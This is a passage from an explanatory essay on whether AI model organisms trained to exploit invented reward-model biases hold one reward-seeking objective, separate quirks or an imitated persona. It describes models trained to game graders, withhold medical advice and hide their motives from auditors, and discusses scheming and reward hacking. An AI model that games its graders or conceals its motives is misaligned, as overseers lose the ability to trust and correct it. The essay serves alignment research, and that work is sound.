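# Do models trained to exploit reward-model biases acquire one objective or a set of quirks?

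## How were models trained to exploit reward-model biases, and what is in dispute?

Reward-model sycophancy, or RM-sycophancy, is a language model's disposition to do whatever it believes its automatic judges rate highly, even when it has learned that the rating is a mistake. Researchers have deliberately trained two models to behave this way, to have a known flaw to study. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the earlier one, made from one of the company's Claude models. When a user asks for an omelette recipe, for example, this model includes chocolate in it.

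The chocolate has two possible explanations. The model may simply have a habit of adding chocolate to recipes. This would be a quirk, meaning a habit that has its own trigger and does not depend on any belief about scores. Or the model may have come to believe that its judge likes chocolate in recipes, and may add it for that reason, as it would add anything else it believed the judge liked. One disposition, a unified objective, would then explain the chocolate and dozens of other oddities. Both explanations predict the chocolate in the omelette, so the omelette alone cannot show which is right.

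### Reward models and their errors

Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. Third, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

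A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a whole answer into a single number, its score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the assumption that links these scores to human preferences. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives A about an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit people's choices.

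Those choices come without reasons, so a reward model can misjudge why people preferred an answer. If people tended to pick longer answers because they were often more thorough, the model may end up rewarding length itself. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF and calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, partly because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

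A reward-model bias is a feature of responses that a reward model scores highly even though people do not want it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing and responses with made-up content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) covers five reward models, some of them state of the art, and finds failures including ones related to length, uncertainty and position. Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity reduces some of these failures, but others are too complex for that to work.

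Pleasing a reward model is different from pleasing a user. User sycophancy is the more familiar failing, in which a model agrees with, praises or validates the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The two overlap because reward models imitate human ratings and people often like to hear that they are right, so flattery can earn a high score. Wang and colleagues list sycophancy among the attributes that earlier work has found reward models to favor. A flattering answer therefore reveals little about whether the model is trying to please the user or the reward model. Adding chocolate to an omelette is more informative, because hardly any user would ask for it and a model that cared only about the user's approval would leave it out.

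### The Haiku organism

Anthropic's researchers built their model for an exercise in which teams tried to find its flaw without being told what it was. The researchers needed to know the flaw to judge the teams' answers, so they chose one and trained the model to have it. A model deliberately trained to have a known flaw is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology laboratories. This one was trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku and is referred to here as "the Haiku organism".

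The researchers began with a list of 52 fictional reward-model biases, errors that a reward model might hypothetically make. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, who later rebuilt the model from the same material, give a good many of them, including these:

- Recipes score higher with chocolate in them, even where it is completely inappropriate, as in hummus or French onion soup.
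- Python code scores higher when variable names look like userName, although the convention in Python is user_name.
- Answers to health questions score lower when they encourage the user to see a doctor. A user who reports slurred speech and no feeling in the left side of the face urgently needs that encouragement.
- Answers about sport score higher when they ask which teams the user supports, even if the question was how wide a basketball is.
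- A country's name scores higher with its population after it in brackets.

Nine of the biases apply only to responses in a particular language. A model can exploit a fair number of the biases only by leaving out something that would naturally appear, such as semicolons, mentions of climate change or advice to stretch, because the imagined reward model penalizes it. The biases are so varied that someone who knew only that a model puts chocolate in hummus could not guess how it names its variables.

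Because the biases are invented, the researchers taught the model about them through synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model generates documents such as articles and papers that treat a claim as true, and the model under study trains on them as it would on ordinary web text. These documents describe reward models as having the biases and credit the discovery to a fictional Oxford study. They do not show an assistant acting on the biases, for example by adding chocolate to a recipe.

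The supposed objective works through a belief about what scores well, so it matters whether a model trained on such documents believes them or can only recite them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on 24 false facts in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A model trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F used that figure even in reasoning several steps removed from it, when estimating what a bakery would spend on maintaining its equipment. Document-trained models also defended planted facts in debate with an adversarial model, while models given the claim only in a prompt abandoned it much more often. The technique worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could still distinguish all but the most plausible planted falsehoods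 from truths.

The idea that a reward model favours chocolate doesn't contradict basic world knowledge, so the 52 claims about reward-model biases were probably among the easier ones to get a model to believe, though this is a guess based on results with other facts. The evidence that the model believes the claims seems reasonably good, but it is harder to tell whether those beliefs drive its behaviour.

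After the reading stage, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. Sheshadri and colleagues report that they combined supervised finetuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning. SFT trains a model to imitate example responses by adjusting it, word by word, until it is more likely to produce them. Here, a model had written the examples under special instructions.

That left five biases that the model had read about but never practised exploiting. The researchers tested it on these held-out biases and on new ones introduced only at test time. Anthropic reports that the model exploits biases it was not trained to exploit, and bases its interpretation on how little the biases have in common. It argues that if chocolate and variable names are connected only by the model's knowledge that both raise the score, then a model that practised one and spontaneously does the other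 must be doing it for the score.

### The Llama organism

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot examine its internals. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model with downloadable weights, and released the resulting model and its training data. Their stated aim was to give other researchers a testbed for auditing techniques. Most of what researchers outside Anthropic have learned about RM-sycophants comes from this Llama version, which was trained somewhat differently from the Haiku one.

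The team first trained the Llama model on the same documents as the Haiku organism, covering all 52 biases. For the practice stage, it replaced both SFT and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023), because reinforcement learning needs complex infrastructure with limited open-source support.

DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, measuring each probability against that of a fixed copy of the model from before training. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get more weight, and in experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model or generate and score new answers during training.

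SFT raises the probability of everything in an example response, including accidental features. DPO trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better, and the model learns mainly from the differences between them because whatever they share mostly cancels out. Lambert makes the related point that preference training in general acts on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. For the Llama organism, the difference was sycophancy itself, since the preferred response in each pair exploited more of the fictional biases than the other.

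In this stage of the Llama organism's training, another language model counted the biases in each response, and the counts determined which response was preferred. This stage didn't use a reward model trained on human ratings, and the reward model whose scores the organism is supposedly trying to maximize exists only in the documents it was trained on.

The replication's numbers differ slightly from the original's. The documents describe 52 biases, but Sheshadri and colleagues count 51 for the DPO stage, where they trained on 46 and held out 5. The missing one is probably a supposed dislike of responses that admit to flaws in RLHF, which they dealt with separately. Both teams also trained their models not to admit the motive behind their behaviour. The models' denials are therefore weak evidence, and researchers need other ways to determine the motive.

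### The dispute

The people who built these models describe them as having an objective. Anthropic describes a general tendency to do whatever the model believes reward models rate highly. Sheshadri and colleagues say the Llama organism "has internalized its misaligned objective". Other researchers have adopted this description. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models, most of which have a single planted behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, they distinguish the Llama organism from these models because its dozens of behaviours are "in service of a unified hidden goal".

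The team's own experiment gave less clear results. They trained an introspection adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, across many models with known planted behaviours, so that any model with the adapter would describe what it had learned to do. They attached it to the Llama organism and asked 100 general questions about the organism's behaviour. Its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, including one held-out bias, compared with 2 without the adapter. None of the answers described trying to score well with a reward model.

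Taken at face value, this answer suggests a set of quirks, because it lists behaviours without giving a reason that connects them. But the adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, which is a different task from reporting the reason behind several. The model organism had also been trained against making this admission. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that such adapters can reveal many behaviours without necessarily finding the root cause. That conclusion is fair, but it assumes that a root cause exists, which is the point in dispute.

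The two accounts could both be partly right. Training on forty-six biases could give the model forty-six separate habits and a weaker general tendency to do what scores well. In that case, the model might add chocolate to an omelette out of habit, but show a bias it had only read about because it believes that doing so scores well. The dispute would then be about which behaviours come from habit, which come from the general tendency, and in what proportion.

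The dispute matters in practice to a developer who notices the model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes and trains it away. If the habit was a quirk, that particular problem is solved, and the developer can remove the remaining habits one at a time, in any order, until none are left. The developer can leave the model's beliefs about reward models alone, since on this account they don't cause the habits.

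If the model has a unified objective, the list of behaviours it might show has no end. Training against chocolate might teach the model only that chocolate is no longer rewarded, and leave intact the disposition that produced it. New behaviours would then appear whenever the model's beliefs about reward changed. A credible article reporting that reward models had come to favour rhyme could be enough to make it rhyme, even if it had never been trained to rhyme and had not done so in any earlier test. On the other hand, the developer would have only one disposition to remove, and removing it would eliminate the chocolate, the variable names and the failure to advise seeing a doctor.

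The difference matters more with real reward models, because nobody has a full list of their biases. Wang and colleagues' method found previously unknown ones, and presumably others remain. A model with a set of quirks would have learned to exploit whichever biases its training happened to reinforce, while a model with the objective would be ready to exploit any bias as soon as it learned of it, whether from training, a document or a remark in the conversation.

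## What would tell a single objective from a set of quirks?

However often a model adds chocolate to omelettes, that behaviour alone cannot show why. More generally, *From personas to intentions* argues that a catalogue of what models do on familiar prompts gives no principled way to choose between motives that produce the same behaviour. Researchers also need to look inside the model, or make a change after which the motives would produce different behaviour. A model might exploit the biases because it has a single objective, because it has learned a set of quirks, or because it is imitating AI systems it has read about.

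### Three readings

On the single-objective reading, the model exploits a bias because it believes reward models favour the resulting behaviour. The main support for this reading is that the biases have little else in common. Anthropic also reports that the Haiku organism, when not trained to conceal its motive, readily admitted to wanting a high score, which fits this reading. The reading is also simple, because one disposition and a list of beliefs explain everything the model practised and whatever it does when it learns of another bias.

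On the quirks reading, each behaviour is a habit with its own trigger. A request for a recipe triggers the addition of chocolate, and a request for Python triggers camelCase names such as userName. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, which earns reward without any reasoning about reward. It also describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. The model organisms' training could have worked in the same way, since forty-odd habits were enough to do well in it. This reading also allows for some spillover, since a model that has learned to add film recommendations to its answers may become more likely to add other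 things.

On the imitation reading, the model behaves as it believes AI systems behave and does not aim to score well. Anthropic has proposed a "persona selection model" in which a language model is like an actor or author who can simulate many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. Training on text about AI systems could change that character. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses a related worry, self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models trained on depictions of misaligned AI come to behave that way.

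The organisms had plenty of material to imitate. Their documents don't demonstrate the behaviours, but many explicitly discuss language models exploiting the biases, according to a comment on Anthropic's announcement by Sam Marks, one of the Haiku organism's creators. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Llama organism to conceal its motive, one of its replies described its way of giving probabilities as "a common trait among many AI language models". The reply then attributed the trait to reward-model biases, so it fits the objective reading as well.

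Marks's comment also contains an objection to the imitation explanation. Reading the documents was not enough to make the model exploit the biases, so the researchers also needed the practice stage. A defender could reply that practice taught the model which character to play, the kind of AI that puts chocolate in recipes, and that the model filled in the rest of the character from what it had read.

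### What each reading predicts

A simple rule can express each reading. Let P(b) be the probability that the model exploits bias b when a prompt allows it, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same curve that turns reward-model scores into preferences. σ converts any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(3) is about 0.95.

- **Objective:** P(b) = σ(α + β·r(b)). Here r(b) is how much the model believes that b changes a reward model's score, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. The number β is how strongly such beliefs move its behaviour, and it is the same for every bias. The baseline α is what the model would do without any such belief.
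- **Quirks:** P(b) = σ(w_b), where w_b is a separate weight for each bias.
- **Imitation:** P(b) = σ(α + γ·f(b)), where f(b) is how often the documents attribute b to AI systems, and γ is how strongly the model copies what it has read about them.

Practice on some biases might affect the others by raising β or γ. A higher β makes the model more likely to exploit every bias it believes exists, including the held-out ones. A higher γ makes it more likely to exploit every bias that the documents attribute to AI systems. Under the quirks rule, practising 47 biases raises 47 weights and leaves the other five unchanged.

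| Test | Objective | Quirks | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out biases | Exploits them, because it believes they score well | Leaves them alone, apart from spillover | Exploits those that the documents attribute to AI systems |
| New preferences, attributed to a reward model or to another evaluator | Follows the reward model's preferences more often | Treats both alike | Treats both alike, unless it infers that AI systems follow reward models |
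| Reversal: the model comes to believe that reward models penalize a practised behaviour | Stops | Continues | Continues, as long as it believes that AI systems still do it |
| Internal structure | One representation of what reward models favour drives all the behaviours | Separate mechanisms, so that disabling one spares the rest | One representation of how AI systems behave drives all the behaviours |

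The held-out test detects quirks well but is poor at distinguishing an objective from imitation, because the same documents supply both r(b) and f(b). Experimenters could distinguish the two by writing two sets of documents. In the first, reward models would favour rhyme, but no AI system would have learned to rhyme. In the second, AI systems would rhyme constantly, although reward models were indifferent to it. A model with the objective should rhyme when given the first set, and an imitator should rhyme when given the second.

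Comparing evaluators tests more directly whether a model is attached to reward models in particular, but a model with a single objective could still fail the test. Højmark and colleagues warn that models can be suspicious of claims placed in the prompt, and a model that doubts a claim about reward models has no reason to act on it. The objective might also be broader than the researchers intended. A model that tries to please whoever is judging it would follow a mathematician's preferences as readily as a reward model's, but one disposition would still produce all its behaviours.

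Reversal is useful because it tests practised behaviours, where habit should be strongest. But training a model on new documents may change more than the intended belief. Suppose a model learns that its grader (the process that scores its output) prefers one way of writing Python loops, and it starts writing them that way. Højmark and colleagues point out that the model may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users want the same thing, or the training may just have made that style more salient. They address this by making the grader's preference conflict with another party's.

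Reversing the claim about chocolate would partly avoid the problem, because documents saying that reward models dislike chocolate would still bring chocolate to mind. If the model stopped adding it anyway, salience could hardly be the reason. The model might still have concluded that users dislike chocolate too, so the documents would need to make clear that users' tastes hadn't changed.

Finding one internal mechanism behind many behaviours would be evidence against separate quirks, but a model that imitates other AI systems could also have a single mechanism. Researchers would have to show that the mechanism depends on what the model believes reward models favour, for instance by changing that belief while holding fixed its beliefs about other AI systems.

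### How much a result should change one's mind

We can combine the results of such tests with Bayes' rule. We multiply each reading's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the observed result if that reading is true, and then rescale the products to add up to one. The likelihoods below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose the three readings start out equally probable and the model then exploits held-out biases. Suppose also that the probability of this result is 0.9 under the objective reading, 0.8 under imitation and 0.1 under quirks, because separate quirks would have to spill over to biases the model wasn't trained to exploit. The probability of the objective reading is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1), or 0.50, compared with 0.44 for imitation and 0.06 for quirks.

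Suppose a second test finds that the model does not favour the reward model over other evaluators. Assume this result has a likelihood of 0.3 under the objective hypothesis, 0.8 under imitation and 0.9 under quirks. The likelihood is slightly lower under imitation than under quirks because an imitator might infer that AI systems go along with reward models.

| Reading | Prior | After exploiting held-out biases | After then not favouring the reward model | The same, if the second test is weak |
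|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Imitation | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Quirks | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The last column replaces the objective's likelihood of 0.3 with 0.8. That would be reasonable if the test were so weak that even a model devoted to reward models would usually show no preference for them, perhaps because it disbelieved the prompt. All three readings then predict the null result about equally well, so the result hardly changes their probabilities. People who disagree about what a null result means may therefore be disagreeing about how good the test is. Researchers can make progress on this by running the same test on a model that they have other reasons to think favours reward models.

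In this example, the held-out evidence multiplies the odds of an objective against quirks by nine, but the odds of an objective against imitation by only 1.125. Successes on five held-out biases would not be five independent results, because if spillover or a flaw in the test explains one, it may well explain the others. Multiplying the odds against quirks by nine for each bias, which would make them about 59,000 to one, would therefore overstate the evidence.

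### Does training on reward create a goal of reward?

Arguments about what training does to a model bear on whether the example's equal priors are fair. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argued that reward shapes a trained system without becoming its goal. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, and he argued that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such systems.

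Turner argues that when a system earns reward, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the action. He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's network is probably processing rubbish and bins as it does this, so training strengthens those computations. The AI may later work out that the button causes the strengthening, but it still has no motive to seize the button, because training never reinforced any thought about it.

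Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects just as much. The same reasoning applies to the Llama organism. Its preferred responses contained more of the fictional biases, and a model could produce them either by consulting its beliefs about reward models or by having a habit for each bias.

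Turner later added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of a system's actions directly, without having it plan using a model of its environment. DPO is not one of these methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the online writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. He accepts that if a system already makes choices because of expected reward, reinforcement can strengthen that tendency. The model organisms were trained on a large amount of text about what reward models favour before they were trained to act on it, so they had the thoughts about reward that the rubbish-collecting AI lacked.

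According to a later argument, models have this kind of knowledge but are still indifferent to reward itself. The argument is based on demand characteristics, a term from psychology for the cues that lead participants to guess an experiment's purpose and change their behaviour to match. Language models have read about RLHF and how developers test models, so they can guess what a particular exercise rewards. They can do this without wanting the reward, just as people don't seek out an action merely because they are told it produces a strong reinforcement signal in the brain. But because graders are imperfect, a model that reasons about what the grader will reward sometimes outscores one that just does the task, so reinforcement learning makes such reasoning more common. If this is right, the reasoning should fade when nothing suggests an evaluation, whereas a model that sought high scores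 as a means to some further goal would keep pursuing that goal.

Both arguments are compatible with the objective reading as this rule defines it. A large β means that beliefs about reward strongly affect behaviour, which could be true of a model that places no value on reward. But the arguments do undermine the inference from "the model does what it believes will score well" to "the model wants a high score". Anthropic makes that inference when it describes the Haiku organism as acting to get a high score.

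Simplicity, on the other hand, favors a general tendency to seek reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this case by comparing motives that could lead a model to do well in training. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or at something closely tied to being selected. Schemers pursue a long-term goal and seek selection as a means to it. Kludges are collections of narrower drives that happen to do well together, such as a set of quirks. A fitness-seeker's single goal applies in every context, so many kinds of task can reinforce it, whereas only recipe tasks reinforce a habit about recipes.

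Turner concedes a version of this. He writes that with a broad curriculum, many tasks may together reinforce thinking about reward, while each task-specific structure is reinforced only in its own narrow context. He adds that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. The organisms' training was unusually broad, since it covered recipes, code, medicine, sport and several languages, and the model's beliefs about reward models were relevant to all of them. A general disposition is therefore more plausible in the organisms than Turner's argument alone would suggest. But imitation is just as simple, since it also uses a single rule for all the biases, so simplicity is mainly an argument against quirks.

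### Wanting reward for itself or as a means

A model that acts on its beliefs about reward may seek reward for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or for some other end, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later (instrumental reward-seeking). Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both.

The two motives look alike because a high score usually serves both. Suppose two models believe that chocolate raises the score of a recipe. One adds it because it values the score, and the other because it expects developers to retrain a model that scores badly. Both would exploit a held-out bias, and both would stop adding chocolate if they learned that reward models now penalize it. None of the tests in the first table can tell them apart, because β measures how much a belief about reward matters to the model, whatever the reason.

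To distinguish a model that cares only about its current reward from a schemer, which seeks reward to serve a further goal, researchers need a situation in which reward and that goal conflict. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if the developers will then decline to deploy it. A schemer should hold back, because it would lose the influence it wants if it were found out. But a model may not believe the offer. If it suspects that developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it does, it could behave well even if it cares only about reward.

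Redwood Research also argues that scheming takes an extra piece of reasoning, that reward is worth seeking only as long as it serves the long-term goal. If training never requires that reasoning, the model may lose it and simply seek reward. This is a reason to think terminal reward-seeking is somewhat more likely, though it rests on a guess about what training preserves. Some fitness-seekers would also pass an honest test, because they want to be the model that developers deploy. Like schemers, they would give up a reward now to remain in use, but they have no long-term goal.

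### Unity comes in degrees

The three rules describe pure cases, but a real model could follow all of them at once. The combined rule is P(b) = σ(α + w_b + β·r(b) + γ·f(b)), where w_b represents habit, β·r(b) represents belief about reward, and γ·f(b) represents imitation.

Some invented numbers illustrate such a mixture. Suppose that, ignoring imitation, α is −3, so that without training the model would exploit any bias about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that practice adds a habit weight of 3 for chocolate, and that belief about reward adds 1.5 for both chocolate and a held-out bias. The model then adds chocolate 82 per cent of the time and exploits the held-out bias 18 per cent of the time. If it comes to believe that neither behaviour changes reward-model scores, the rates fall to 50 and 5 per cent.

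An experimenter who tested only chocolate might conclude that the model has quirks, because most of the behaviour survives the change of belief. Testing only the held-out bias might suggest an objective instead, because nearly three-quarters of the exploitation disappears. The belief contributes 1.5 in both cases, so whether the model has one objective is a question of how large β is compared with the habit weights. To answer it, experimenters need to test both practised and held-out biases.

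β can also differ between biases. A model might follow its beliefs about formatting but still tell someone with slurred speech to see a doctor, because other training gave it a strong reason to. Its objective would then cover only some of the biases.

The strength of the disposition could also depend on the situation. Redwood Research expects real fitness-seekers to have mixed motives. It distinguishes models that always act as if they might be in training from models that give reward less weight the more confident they are that they are in deployment. Other motives would have more influence on the second kind in ordinary conversations with users. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives another reason to measure the mixture, even when the visible behaviour is identical. As it became more capable, a competent reward-seeker would have an incentive to find new ways of getting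 what it wants, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks would be unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently.

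## What does exploiting untrained biases show?

Both organisms exploit reward-model biases that were described in their training text but that they were never trained to exploit. Anthropic reports this for the Haiku organism, but its summary gives no rates. The Llama organism's developers describe their test in much more detail.

### The held-out test

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the model on five of the 46 biases it had practised exploiting and on all five they had held out. For each bias, Claude wrote 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to exploit it, so each version of the model produced 1,000 answers. Another language model judged whether each answer exploited the bias. The team ran the test at each stage of training to compare the model that had only read the documents with the same model after DPO and after it had learned to conceal its motive.

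They plot the rates in charts and describe only the direction in words. DPO raised exploitation of the practised and the held-out biases, and the concealment training left both at about the same level. (A version trained with SFT instead of DPO got worse at exploiting the held-out biases.)

The team also discarded any training example from the practice stage in which a language-model classifier found that one of the five held-out biases was present or could have been. Direct practice could therefore explain the rise only if the classifier missed a fair number of examples.

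### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic concludes from the Haiku organism's behaviour that the model exploits new biases to get a high score. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The model exploits biases that it never practised exploiting.
2. Practice on the other biases brought this about, because reading the documents was not enough.
3. Nothing connects the practised biases to the unpractised ones except the model's belief that reward models score all of them highly.
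4. So the model exploits the unpractised biases for the sake of the score.

This is a good argument against the quirks reading. Practising biases such as recommending films, telling people to vote and urging them to keep up with technology could have given the Llama organism a loose habit of adding things nobody asked for. That habit might lead the model to add something to a recipe, but it wouldn't explain why it adds chocolate in particular. If the model had never practised adding chocolate, it could only have got the idea from the documents, so they must be affecting its behaviour.

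The argument is weaker for some biases than for others. A model exploits about a dozen of the 52 biases by leaving something out. A model that has learned to fill its answers with mentions of films and voting might leave out advice to stretch without having any belief about such advice. Some biases also resemble each other, so a habit learned in one programming language could carry over to another. Such spillover could explain more or less of the result depending on which five biases the team held out.

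### How much can five biases establish?

With 100 prompts, the measured rate for a single bias should be within about ten percentage points of the true rate. The small number of biases is a bigger limitation. If exploitation of each bias were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all five would rise one time in 32, so five rises would be suggestive but not overwhelming evidence. If we treat the five as a random sample of the biases that the model might read about without practising, five rises would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a rise in only 55 per cent of such biases.

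An average over the five untrained biases can also hide differences between them. If the average is 40 per cent, the model might exploit each bias in two answers out of five, which would suggest a general disposition. It might instead always exploit two of the biases and never the other three, which would look more like spillover from trained biases that those two happen to resemble.

A small set of test items is more convincing when the items agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used only three features of coding style to measure whether models follow their graders. Using three instead of one let the team check whether the features gave similar results, and the correlation between them was quite high. The same check on the five held-out biases would be informative, especially if the team studying those biases rotated which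 five it held out and retrained the model.

### Prompts that make the bias obvious

Sheshadri and colleagues told Claude to make the opportunity to exploit each bias very obvious and to choose cases where exploiting it would be plainly inappropriate. The sample prompts for the chocolate bias are requests for a Caesar salad dressing and a proper martini. In one prompt for the bias against recommending a doctor, the user's arm is bent at a weird angle after a fall.

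This makes each positive result stronger evidence that the model learned the bias. Almost no ordinary model would put chocolate in a martini, so one that does probably picked up the idea from the documents or from practice. But the rates measure how often the model exploits a bias when given an obvious opportunity, and they could be quite different in everyday conversation.

It's hard to say whether the obvious prompts raise or lower the rates overall. A prompt that asks for the proper way to name Python variables mentions variable names directly, which may cue what the model learned about them in training. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state a planted fact when asked about it directly but failed to use it in more complex tasks, so the obvious prompts probably raise the rates. But the model's other training works harder against a behaviour the more inappropriate it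 is, which could lower them. A model that doesn't suggest a doctor for a mild cold might still suggest one for a broken arm.

These effects matter less for comparing stages of training than for estimating how often the model misbehaves, because each version of the model faces the same kind of prompt. But the prompts could still exaggerate the change between stages if practice mainly taught the model to respond to obvious opportunities.

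### Errors by the judge

The judge in this test is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and picks out which biases from a list the answer exploits. For biases that involve leaving something out, the judge has to decide whether the thing is missing where it would naturally appear, which is harder than noticing an addition such as chocolate.

If the judge makes errors at the same rates at every stage, they mainly shrink the measured differences between stages, and they can't create a difference where there is none. Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other answers. A model that never exploits a bias would appear to exploit it 10 per cent of the time, and one that exploits it 30 per cent of the time would appear to do so 34 per cent of the time. A real difference of 30 points would therefore be measured as 24.

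The judge's errors could create an apparent rise in exploitation if it wrongly flagged the trained model's responses more often. This is a realistic worry because the classifier whose counts decided which responses DPO favoured appears to have had the same instructions for spotting exploited biases as the judge in the test. If the classifier tended to count some irrelevant feature, such as general oddness, as exploitation, DPO would have taught the model to produce that feature, and the judge would have counted it again in the test. Part of the apparent rise on held-out biases could come from this.

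The instructions were also somewhat unclear, because they told the classifier that decided whether a bias could have applied to an answer to be both inclusive and conservative. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that this classifier may have been the less accurate of the two, and so may have let through examples in which the model could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. They don't report comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. Having people label a few hundred answers from before and after DPO would resolve most of these doubts.

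Even with these problems, the habits don't seem wholly separate. The judge would have to be wrong in a rather particular way to create the effect, and Anthropic reports the same general finding for a different model trained with a different method. The problems are better reasons to doubt the effect's size than its existence.

### The documents link the biases too

The third premise, that nothing else connects the biases, is the weak one. Many of the documents discuss language models that exploit the biases, which also connects these behaviours as things that AI systems do. If the model is imitating those systems, it should exploit the held-out biases as well.

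This second connection appears in one of the Llama organism's outputs. Before the concealment training, Sheshadri and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The user it invented complained about needless decimal places and mentioned "studies showing that AI models tend to do this even when it's not appropriate", but didn't mention reward models. One sample is weak evidence, and in others from the same stage the behaviour is attributed to reward models, but the model had evidently learned to associate the behaviour with AI systems in general.

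Højmark and colleagues designed their documents to avoid this problem. They wanted to know whether models follow a grader's preferences, so they checked the background story for each set of documents by hand to make sure that the documents describe what the grader rewards and never show a model acting on it. They explain that if the documents had shown AI models adopting a convention, a model could simply have copied them, and the result would not have been evidence of reward-seeking. The documents used for the two organisms don't meet that standard.

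Their early experiments also suggested a third possible connection. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents falsely saying that EU law required a certain style of Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. An organism could similarly conclude that if reward models favour something, its users or developers probably want it, and then act to please them. The organisms' documents partly block this inference by calling the preferences mistakes, but the Python result suggests that a model may not need much evidence to make it.

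### Does the failure of reading alone rule out imitation?

The Haiku organism's creators answer the worry about imitation by pointing out that training on the documents did not by itself make the model exploit the biases. If the model were simply copying the AI systems described in them, one might expect it to start exploiting the biases at once.

The Llama results fit this reply less well. The SFT version exploited the held-out biases less often than the model that had only read the documents, so the document-trained model must have exploited them at least sometimes, despite never having practised them.

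A few things could explain that. Training on the documents may have produced some exploitation by itself, as we would expect from imitation. The judge may have flagged answers that didn't exploit a bias. Or Llama may already have shown some of the behaviours before training on the documents, which is plausible for biases that only require leaving something out. Comparing the document-trained model with the original Llama on the same held-out biases, using the same judge, would separate these explanations.

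A difference in method might explain why training on documents alone would affect Llama more than Haiku. The Haiku organism's creators put a short tag before each document during training, but Sheshadri and colleagues left it out. Højmark and colleagues dropped a similar tag from their training because the model ties the planted knowledge to the tag and is less likely to use that knowledge without it. This explanation is a guess, since nobody seems to have trained either organism with and without the tag.

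Even so, reading seems to have had a modest effect on Llama. When Sheshadri and colleagues collected responses for DPO, the document-trained model exploited the relevant biases less when they didn't tell it to maximize its score. The lowest-scoring responses typically exploited none. The reply therefore seems right that the exploitation came mostly from practice. The question is whether this counts against imitation.

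### How practice could bring out imitation

Exploiting untrained biases need not show that a model has acquired one objective, if training taught it which of the characters it had read about to play. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect this: training a model on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

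In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested reading combined with practice, using invented characters. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. The researchers trained models on 1,000 documents about Acaciawl, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 questions and answers in which the model names the owl as its favourite animal. Finally, they asked the models about their favourite tree.

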